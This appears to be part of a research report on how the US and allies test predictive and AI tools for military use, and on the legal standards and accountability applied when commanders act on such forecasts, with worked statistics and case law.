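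GAO wants programmes to test earlier and more often. They would involve testers when planning a purchase, test in repeated rounds, give testers access to digital twins (detailed computer models of the equipment) and keep asking users for their opinions. The policies for software and urgent purchases already included some of this, but those for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route that skips some of the usual steps, mostly did not. Officials at the Air Force's test centre said that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so developers went on working without those findings.

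The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, after seeing a draft of the report, it ordered its own reforms, including streamlined test requirements and reduced test oversight. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 recommendations by August 2026. Hegseth's field experiments resemble the repeated testing that GAO recommends, but they can replace it only if somebody records and scores the results.

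### The test office after the cuts

In May 2025, Hegseth had ordered the Director's office to cut its civilian staff to 30 posts and end its contractor support, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He said that a review had found redundant work that no law required, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a separate report published on 30 June, examines the results:

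| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 5.8, then 3.8 |

The last row divides the length of the list by the number of posts, including administrative ones. Press accounts of the cuts differ partly because some posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled.

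The office dropped some of the 92 programmes because they had finished testing, ended or merged, not for lack of staff. But the action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had to cover more programmes, unfamiliar fields, or both. For about two months they had trouble getting test data, because the order had stopped work under the contract with the institute that stores the data. They also had less of the secure space needed for classified work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that they reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise.

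The officers warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not name a weapon that had reached troops this way, though undocumented shortfalls would be hard for an auditor to find. GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes.

Oversight is thinnest in the middle tier. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of the tier's roughly 110 programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Action officers feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational testing.

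None of the review's three main questions was about AI. However, Military Times reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and the office may have lost some of its knowledge of AI as a result. By contrast, the cyber programme fell from ten posts to five but had recovered to nine by January 2026, according to GAO.

GAO made no formal recommendations, and the Pentagon responded to its draft only with technical comments. The testing office told GAO it was analysing its workforce and workload. As of May 2026, it had not sent Congress an overdue report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. In August, members of the armed services committees complained in the letter from Senator Warren's office that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Outsiders had used those reports to learn how weapons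 performed in tests.

### What Congress has ordered

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, includes measures meant to protect the office. It amends *10 U.S.C. Chapter 4* to require the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Secretary must also give Congress a certification before abolishing certain cyber red teams that support operational testing.

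The act's main provision on testing AI, set out in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), goes well beyond weapons. It requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validation. The deadlines are:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
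| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in each functional area |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system |

A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department and be part of, or materially affect, an important information system. It may support military operations or ordinary business such as personnel management. Maven meets the user threshold with more than 100,000 users, but a model that warns 40 intelligence officers about attacks on their bases does not, even though a mistake could kill people.

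The chief AI officer leads the team. That officer's organisation is also under orders to get new models to the troops within 30 days, so it will assess tools it is under pressure to deliver. The act does not list the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as a member, although the Secretary may add other offices.

The timetable is also slow compared with the January memorandum, which came almost 17 months before the framework is due. If a vendor releases a new model every three months, five could reach the troops before the department has a standard way to assess them. Congress may speed up deployment further. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a list of proposals for next year's act, includes a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models and a programme for reporting AI incidents.

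### Britain's directive and NATO's principles

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies wherever the armed forces use AI, from weapons to office software, and covers a system's whole life, from planning and requirements through model development, verification and validation to use. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it follows the directive. Project teams rate a system's ethical risks by how likely and how serious the harm would be, and higher ratings require approval from someone more senior.

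A British version of the attack-warning model with 40 users would need a risk assessment regardless of how many people used it, and it should receive a high risk rating because people could die. In the United States, the same model would fall below the threshold in the 2026 act. Only the service that bought it would be responsible for testing it, unless it was on the Director's oversight list.

The British system is less independent. JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry can change it without asking Parliament. The senior officers who oversee compliance belong to the organisations that want the tools, and the directive does not create a separate testing office that reports to the legislature. It also sets no general pass mark for accuracy, so much depends on how strict the approvers are.

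NATO asks for less than either country. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles of responsible use. Under the reliability principle, each application should have an explicit, well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout its life, following NATO or national certification procedures. The 2024 revision calls for an alliance-wide system of testing and evaluation. These are political commitments that leave most of the detail to members, so one ally could test a forecasting tool for a week, another could test the same tool for a year, and both could claim to follow them.

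### A test plan for forecasts

An ordinary weapon's test plan lists objectives, measures, a schedule, funding, and the data that each decision requires, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University. A forecasting tool needs all of these too, but testers can't finish testing it as they can a fixed device. If they fire 59 fuses chosen at random from a production line and all of them work, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the line's fuses are good, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. That result stays useful as long as the factory makes the fuses the same way and troops use them in similar conditions. A forecasting model can become less accurate when conditions change, even if nobody alters it, and its vendor may replace it several times a year.

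The plan should begin with a stated use. For the truck battalion, this could be to rank the 200 trucks every Monday by their chance of breaking down within 30 days, so that the workshop can inspect the top ten. The plan should also name the simple rule the model has to beat, such as inspecting the oldest trucks, and the result that would make the battalion stop using the model. If nobody writes this down beforehand, the vendor can pick whichever measure looks best afterwards. With 20 independent measures and a 5% significance level, a model no better than the simple rule has a 64% chance of looking significantly different from it on at least one measure.

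The system then has to log every forecast as it makes it, along with the model version, the data it used and what the unit did in response. The log must include the trucks with low scores, or nobody can count the misses. No one should be able to edit it later. The contract needs to give the government the right to use the log. FEMA staff told GAO that they could not share a damage-assessment model's output with other agencies because they had not obtained the necessary data rights.

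Predictions can be scored only once the outcomes are known. The scorer should not work for the vendor or the office that chose the tool, and should use the definition of a breakdown set in the original plan.

Every update needs a new test, because a new version can behave differently even if its name and interface stay the same. The Pentagon's target of 30 days from a model's public release leaves no time for a live test of 30-day forecasts, since even a test begun on release day would produce its first results only as the deadline expired. Testers can run the new version on past cases kept secret from the vendor within hours, although a language model may already have been trained on reports of how public events turned out. Testers should keep adding cases, which the Pentagon's manual suggests but does not require, because a vendor learns a little about the secret set each time it hears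 whether a version passed.

A unit can also run the new version in the background while it still relies on the old one, and log both sets of forecasts. Suppose the difference between their squared errors varies from truck to truck with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a battalion with 200 trucks wants an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.01. It needs about (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 784 forecasts, which would take about four months to collect. Five such battalions that pooled their logs would have enough after one month. For common events such as breakdowns, the armed forces can therefore update a system often and still test each version properly.

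Pooling won't help with a forecast of whether a neighbour will invade, because there are too few invasions. Testers could instead score the model on hundreds of smaller questions, such as whether a particular brigade will leave its barracks this week. They would then have to assume that a model good at those questions is also good at forecasting a war.

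## What does the law require of someone who acts on a prediction?

No test removes all uncertainty from a prediction, so a commander has to decide whether it is reliable enough to act on. For attacks, the most detailed rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty better known as Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, still obliges all three to spare civilians, take precautions and avoid excessive harm, though states disagree about some details.

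### The rules for an attack

Article 57 of the treaty requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, adds that they must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practicable at the time. A gun crew under fire may have two minutes to check a target, while staff planning a strike for next week can send a drone to look at the building twice.

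Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A model that estimates whether someone is a fighter is making a classification rather than a prediction, because it estimates a fact about the present.

The rule of proportionality depends on forecasts. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Before bombing a bridge, a commander has to estimate how many civilians will be on it when the bomb lands and how much its loss will slow the enemy. Commanders made such estimates long before machine learning. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*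 notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and that commanders treat the result as one source of information among several.

### Judging a forecast that turned out wrong

In the autumn of 1944, a German army under General Lothar Rendulic retreated from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark. Rendulic expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he removed most of the population and destroyed the province's houses, roads and ports. The Soviets did not follow in the strength he had expected.

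The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records that an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic of this charge. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the danger had not existed, but held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Rendulic knew that the Soviets had excellent troops, two or three land routes and ships that could land forces behind him. Cold weather and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges concluded that an honest judgment based on those facts was not a crime, even if it was wrong.

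Lawyers now treat this "Rendulic Rule" as settled, but the tribunal may have applied it badly. *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage* finds that the judges did not consider all the available information. An international tribunal had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts 500 days earlier. Later research also suggests that the timing and scale of the destruction did not match the threat as it developed. To judge how the situation looked to a commander, a court needs a reliable record of what the commander knew, and that record would include a forecast that nobody can edit afterwards.

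The rule does not protect commanders who avoid learning the facts. In the same judgment, the tribunal held that a general in charge of occupied territory must demand further reports if those he receives are incomplete, and cannot use his failure to do so as a defence.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set a similar standard when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. Under the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a court must ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The tribunal's digest of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), stresses that the proportionality rule uses the words "expected" and "anticipated" and does not refer to the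 actual damage. It also cites Germany's declaration, when it ratified the treaty, that such decisions should not be judged in hindsight.

A tribunal can use this standard to convict as well as to acquit. One of the attacks was the shelling of a crowd at a football match. The tribunal found that anyone planning it would clearly have expected excessive harm to civilians, although about half the victims were soldiers and a lawyer looking only at the result might have defended the attack.

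### What a score adds

A model's score is one more piece of information, and no treaty specifies how accurate a model must be. Whether it is reasonable to rely on the score depends on what the commander knows about it and what else the staff could check in the time available.

As with suicide prediction, a commander can learn very little from an accuracy figure alone. If 3% of a territory's adults are fighters, and a model flags 90% of them and 10% of civilians, a flagged person has only a 22% chance of being a fighter. A commander therefore needs the positive predictive value among the people the model is scoring. The commander also needs to know how recent that figure is, because the ICRC warns that data can quickly lose their value once a war begins and the enemy changes its behaviour.

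The ban on hindsight applies to each decision separately. If investigators find that 30 of the last 100 people a model flagged were civilians, that finding doesn't make the earlier attacks unlawful, but it becomes part of the information available for the next decision. A commander who keeps using the model in the same way can no longer claim that similar errors were unforeseeable.

The law is less clear on whether a probability can settle doubt about a person's status. Article 50 sets no percentage. Britain declared on ratifying the treaty that the presumption of civilian status applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information. The Pentagon used to deny in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained such a presumption, but since revising the manual in 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information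 indicates otherwise. The judges in the Galić case asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was a combatant.

Under any of these versions, 90% may be enough in one case and too little in another. If the score comes from phone records and a drone could watch the man for a day, the attacker hasn't yet done everything feasible to verify his status. If the same man is running towards a patrol with what looks like a rocket launcher, there is no time for more checks, and his behaviour is much stronger evidence than the score.

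The method for deciding when to inspect a truck, which divides the cost of acting by the cost of the failure, can't be used to decide whether to attack a person. Suppose a man has a 10% chance of being a bomb-maker who would kill 50 people. Killing him would lower the expected number of deaths, but an attacker can't reasonably believe that someone is a fighter when he is probably a civilian. The ICTY also rejected the argument that military necessity can justify targeting civilians. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss (2019) do argue that the certainty a reasonable attacker needs varies with what is at stake. That might justify acting at 80% in one case and waiting for 95% in another, but it would hardly justify acting at 10%.

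### What soldiers, the Red Cross and academic critics say

The best argument from inside the US military for using these systems is that they leave commanders better informed. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), by Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, applies the Law of War Manual to systems such as Maven that help find enemy guns. The manual requires commanders to assess the available information in good faith. Ezekannagha argues that commanders who use AI can meet this duty only if they know how the system works and build it properly into their procedures. She also asks whether a commander might breach the duty by failing to use a system designed to reduce uncertainty.

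She advises that units should regularly check the system's inputs, name the people responsible for it at each level, and decide who may change its no-strike lists and casualty estimates. She writes that operators must be able to edit the firing commands it proposes, because otherwise the system is in effect making the legal decision, even though a person formally approves the attack.

The ICRC agrees that predictive tools can protect civilians, for example by alerting troops to people nearby or recognising protected emblems. But it insists that a human must decide whether each attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available. It worries most that an officer will become a "rubber stamp" who approves an attack solely because of the system's output. Its strongest argument is that a computer can estimate that an attack will kill six civilians, but somebody has to answer for the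 judgment of whether six is excessive for the military advantage expected. It also warns that when several systems feed into one another, an error in one can spread through the whole plan.

Academic critics doubt that human oversight works. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that time pressure, opaque recommendations and automation bias often make human control illusory. They add that insisting on human oversight where it is ineffective can distract states from better remedies, such as technical safeguards or bans on some weapons. This is a serious objection to the ICRC's position, because requiring a person to decide achieves little if that person has no way to disagree. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also finds that claims of better compliance with the law are hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza.

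All of these positions reject automatic approval. They disagree mainly about whether training and procedure can prevent it. An armed force could test this by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise and counting how many its officers reject. Ezekannagha's procedures may be enough if the officers catch 19 out of 20, but if they catch only two, the critics are right about that headquarters.

Written standards are still incomplete. The international political declaration on military AI calls for "appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes this to mean deliberate decisions informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target and its surroundings. Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026, but an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that commanders have no operational standard for algorithmic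 targeting and must invent their own process. Experts were still writing the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* in May 2026.

### Lavender

The best-known test case for these rules is a reported Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. According to the officers, a manual check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and that the army allowed strikes to kill up to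 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denies the central claims. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people troops may attack. It also says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". According to the military, analysts examine each target independently, officers assess each strike to limit civilian harm, and there is no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

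Both sides agree that analysts used stored data on suspected militants. They disagree about whether software scored people and how carefully anyone checked the results, and no court has examined the evidence. If the officers' account is accurate, a 20-second check of a man asleep at home probably fell far short of what was feasible, since he was not about to fire at anyone. If the military's account is accurate, analysts used the database only to decide where to start looking, which the law allows.

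The reported 90% would be a positive predictive value, which is the right kind of figure to ask for, but it would still mean about 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% confidence interval for the number of wrong names would run from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The figure also measures links to Hamas, which employed police officers and civil servants as well as fighters, so a correct link doesn't prove that someone is a lawful target.

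Estimating when a man will be at home is a forecast, unlike scoring him as a likely fighter, which is a classification. The system reportedly used to make that estimate, "Where's Daddy?", may have involved little forecasting, since Business Standard's *The hyperwar is here* (2026) describes it as a tool to confirm that a target was present before a strike. But any delay before the strike turns the confirmation into a forecast. If a man is at home at 8 p.m. and the bomb falls at 2 a.m., the attacker is predicting that he will still be there six hours later. Abraham's sources described strikes that killed a family after the target had left.

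The number of relatives in the house was also a forecast. Abraham reported that software took the number of people who normally lived in a building and reduced it by the estimated share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half had left, a house where ten people normally lived was counted as holding five. Families usually leave together, so the real number is more likely to be ten or zero, though five may be right on average. A commander who would accept five deaths but not ten needs to know whether the family is still there, and looking at the house might show this.

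### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The US military has confirmed that it uses AI in the campaign against Iran. On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools could reduce work that had taken hours or even days to seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his statement and cites an update from the same day that put the number of targets struck at 5,500. CSET relies on media reports for Maven's part in the campaign. In his statement, Cooper did not say how long people have to decide or how often they reject a recommendation.

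Most of these uses appear to be classification and planning. The most prominent claim about forecasting concerns the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. Business Standard writes that Israeli and American intelligence found him with "predictive intelligence", by combining hacked surveillance feeds, communications data and long-term analysis of his behaviour. It names no source, so this remains an allegation. An informant or an intercepted call could have revealed his location without any model. Even if analysts predicted his movements, someone may have confirmed his location before the strike.

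AI's role in the campaign's worst reported error, an airstrike on a school in Minab, is also unproven. The strike killed about 170 civilians, most of them children, and authorities were investigating whether AI had contributed. In a separate incident that spring, CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that American special operations staff had used AI to help write an intelligence report containing the false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN, further checks exposed the mistake only after aircraft were in the air for an operation against the ship.

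### When is an attack "imminent"?

The rules described so far apply once a war has begun. A different body of law governs whether a state may start using force, and a forecast can matter even more there. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some states and lawyers conclude from this wording that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others, including the United States and Britain, accept force against an imminent attack. The International Court of Justice declined to settle the question in 1986.

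Those who accept anticipatory self-defence disagree about how imminent an attack must be. The narrow view comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a broader list of factors, including how soon the attack may come, how probable and large it is, and whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. The British government adopted the list in 2017. Critics reply that these factors can stretch "imminent" to cover threats that are still far off.

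Even on the broader view, probability is only one factor. Suppose a rival has a constant 2% chance of attacking in any month. The chance of an attack within ten years is then about 91%, but no attack is imminent, and the defender has years for diplomacy. A 40% chance of an attack within two hours, from missiles already fuelled and aimed, is a much stronger case for striking first. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it expected Iraq to build weapons that would later threaten Israel. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

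A high modelled probability is also poor evidence when attacks are rare. Suppose a neighbour has a 0.1% chance of invading in any month, and a model detects 90% of coming invasions but gives a false alarm in 2% of peaceful months. A state that struck first on every warning would start about 22 unnecessary wars for each invasion it pre-empted. A well-calibrated 90% forecast would not have this problem, because it would be right nine times in ten, but no state has seen enough invasions to establish that its model is calibrated at that level.

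Other governments would want to see the facts behind a model's score. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, satellite images of the assembled troops were evidence that outsiders could examine. A model that relies on such images may help analysts combine them, but its score adds no independent proof that a government has decided to attack.

### Who can be liable

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation where appropriate. The injured side does not have to identify the individual whose mistake caused the harm, and the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Lawyers still dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake of fact excuses the state. Enforcement is weak because international courts generally need the state's consent to hear a case. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian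 airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

Criminal liability depends on a person's state of mind. For attacks on civilians, the ICTY held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, which means accepting that a result is possible without being certain of it, but excludes ordinary negligence. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after a mistaken identification. Scharf and Bazzy attribute the mistake to overreliance on data. An Air Force investigation found errors but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

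The difference between recklessness and negligence matters for an officer who never asks for a model's error rate. One passage of the Galić judgment requires proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. The second phrase sounds like negligence, which the judges had just excluded, and the ICTY's digest mentions only awareness. The International Criminal Court may require more than the ICTY did. Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, suggests that recklessness may not be enough under the court's Rome Statute, although its comment concerns attacks on protected buildings.

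Large numbers of targets create a problem that neither court has resolved. Suppose an officer approves strikes on 100 people, knowing that each has a 90% chance of being a fighter and that the errors are independent. The officer may believe that each target is probably a fighter, but the chance that all 100 are fighters is about 1 in 38,000. A prosecutor could argue that the officer knew that some of the people killed as targets would be civilians. The defence could answer that a crime requires a guilty state of mind about a particular attack, and that the officer's belief was reasonable in each attack. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if the officer chose to skip a feasible check that could have removed most of the errors.

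Superiors can be liable for crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If an operator honestly and reasonably trusts a faulty score, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Philosophers discuss such cases as responsibility gaps.

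Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the gap in accountability by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would answer for a system as they do for soldiers, and developers and procurement officers might too. They also propose accessory liability for anyone who knowingly relies on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. They prefer these approaches to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault.

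The accessory proposal seems easier to fit into existing law, because it depends on what a person knew. Software has no intent and cannot commit a crime, so the idea of "digital subordinates" would require extending command responsibility considerably. Courts have reason to hesitate, because judges must interpret criminal statutes strictly, a principle stated in the Galić judgment itself. A procurement officer also has no control over how a brigade uses a system bought years earlier.

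Existing law can still hold a commander responsible once the commander has been warned about a model's errors. Suppose analysts report that a model keeps marking aid workers as fighters, and the commander leaves it in use with the same 20-second check. Operators who know about the reports and keep approving the model's targets may be acting recklessly, which the ICTY treated as criminal. The commander then has notice, through the same reports, that subordinates may be committing crimes.

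## Who should answer when a prediction turns out wrong?

Few wrong predictions reach a court. More often, a unit loses people or equipment, its headquarters opens an inquiry, and careers depend on the findings. In a hypothetical case, a model gives the route of a 12-truck supply convoy a 10% chance of attack that day. The brigade adds an armed escort only when the chance is 15% or more, so the convoy leaves without one. Attackers destroy two trucks and kill three soldiers.

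### What one ambush can prove

The ambush doesn't show that the 10% forecast was wrong, though the soldiers' families may think it does. If the model is well calibrated, attackers should hit about one in ten of the convoys that get this forecast. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that a single event can prove a forecaster wrong only if the forecaster gave a probability of zero or 100%.

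A long record is much more informative. If 200 independent forecasts each correctly give a 10% chance of attack, the expected number of attacks is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4. Anything from 12 to 28 would be unremarkable. A total of 35 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so it would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

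Ten forecasts show almost nothing about whether a predicted risk was accurate. The chance of exactly two attacks in ten trips is 19% if the true risk is 10% per trip and 30% if it is 20%, so no inquiry could tell from ten trips which of those risks was the true one.

Even 200 forecasts can be misleading if the attacks come in clusters. Suppose the convoys travel in 20 groups of ten, and an enemy cell watching the road attacks either every convoy in a group or none. The expected number of attacks is still 20, but the chance of 40 or more is now 13%. Investigators therefore need to know both how many attacks there were and how they were related.

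### Six places to look for a fault

An inquiry can still examine whether anyone made a mistake, given what they could have known that morning. In the convoy case, at least six people or offices might have made one.

| Who | Possible fault | What they could have known | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the data | Left out recent attacks on the same road | That the reports existed | Dated incident reports, compared with the data the model received |
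| Developer | Trained the model on a quiet season and never tested it on a violent one | Its errors on later cases | Training data, test results and version history |
| Approving official | Cleared the model for roads where nobody had tested it | The conditions the tests covered | Test report and signed approval |
| Whoever set the 15% threshold | Never compared the cost of an escort with the losses it prevents | Escorts available and past losses | A memo giving the reasons for 15% |
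| Briefer | Told the commander that the route was safe | The 10% figure and its range | Slides, notes or a recording |
| Commander | Sent the convoy by day when it could have waited for an escort | The briefing, the urgency and the other routes | The order and a log of questions asked |

A mistake may not have affected the decision. Suppose the neighbouring brigade failed to pass on reports of three attacks. The convoy would have had an escort if those reports had raised the forecast to 22%, but would still have left without one if they had raised it only to 13%. Investigators can find out by rerunning the model with the missing reports, if somebody kept the model version and data used that morning.

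Sometimes either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the wrong decision. Suppose the corrected forecast is 13% and a properly reasoned threshold would have been 12%. The brigade would have sent an escort only if both numbers had been right. The data supplier and the officer who set the threshold can each truthfully say that correcting their own mistake alone would have changed nothing. It is fairer to ask whether each of them did their job properly than to look for one person who caused the deaths.

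The briefer's responsibility is easy to overlook. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a civil-protection official of manslaughter over statements made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. The prosecution argued that they had falsely reassured the town, not that they should have predicted the earthquake. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. He had told the public that there was no danger, when the defensible statement was that the probability of an earthquake was small.

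The inquiry may also find that everyone acted reasonably and the convoy was unlucky. The army would still owe the families an explanation and support.

### How the outcome colours the verdict

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. The students rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well.

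One of those experiments had only 20 participants, so *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692. Participants read about a man of 55 who could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision to operate. Those who read about a success rated it 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher, depending on the comparison. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a person who read about a success would give a higher rating than a person who read about a failure about 71% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

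Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed the bias, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is very uncertain. Telling people to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Military officers also judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, Lipshitz and Barak asked Israeli officers to rate military decisions. The outcome affected how the officers rated the decision process, and failures had a larger effect than successes. An inquiry into an ambush is likely to be harsher than the evidence warrants, while a reckless decision to send a convoy is unlikely to be investigated if the convoy arrives safely.

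In September 2009, an American jet bombed two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz in Afghanistan at the request of German forces. Up to 142 people died, most of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. A German prosecutor cleared the officers who called in the strike because they had not known civilians were there. *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes an experiment by the legal scholars Tomer Broude and Inbar Levy that used a case based on this strike and two others. Some participants read that civilians had died and others that none had. All four groups showed outcome bias, but Australian officers showed less than most, and Israeli students with combat experience showed the least.

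Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to outcome bias than legal experts. That is a reason to include experienced officers in an inquiry. The usual reason for excluding them is that they might be lenient toward colleagues, which the experiment could not test.

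An army could reduce the bias by hiding the outcome from the people who judge the decision. A panel would read the files of the ambushed convoy and ten convoys that arrived safely, with each file ending at departure, and rate all eleven decisions. If the panel rated the ambushed convoy's commander no worse than the others, the inquiry would have little reason to single that commander out, though it might still conclude that all eleven convoys should have had escorts.

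### Answering for the method or for the result

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Outcome bias suggests that process accountability is fairer, and many earlier laboratory studies found that it produced better judgment. In those studies, people who had to answer for results stuck to failing plans more often and thought in less complex ways. But most of the studies lasted a single session and used stable tasks in which the experimenters knew the right answers.

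In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe a much longer test, run during the fourth year of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three kinds of accountability for ten months and gave all of them the same 90-minute training. One group answered only for its accuracy. Another answered for its method, judged by the quality of its written reasons and signs of effort, such as how often people updated a forecast. A hybrid group answered equally for both.

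The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated Brier scores, here on a scale from 0 to 2. The outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330, so the outcome group's error was about 16% lower than the process group's. However, forecasters in the process group were clearly better at explaining their reasoning in ways that helped other people forecast more accurately.

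Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could try only one version of each system, and a better process score might have narrowed the gap. The forecasters also had up to 137 questions and learned the result of about three a month. Model developers and intelligence sections work in a similar way, and an army can score their forecasts by the hundred. A commander who sends a few convoys down dangerous roads and loses one has far fewer outcomes to judge by. An army should therefore hold forecasters and developers mainly to their results, and judge a commander's single decision mainly by how the commander made it.

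Pure process accountability can reward paperwork. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that people held accountable for following guidelines tend to conform with little effort, because they can then say they followed best practice. A captain, for example, can tick "reviewed the route forecast" in a few seconds. Part of the process score in the experiment came from counting things like links and comments. The forecasters didn't know exactly what was counted, but officers would know what was on a checklist they had to complete.

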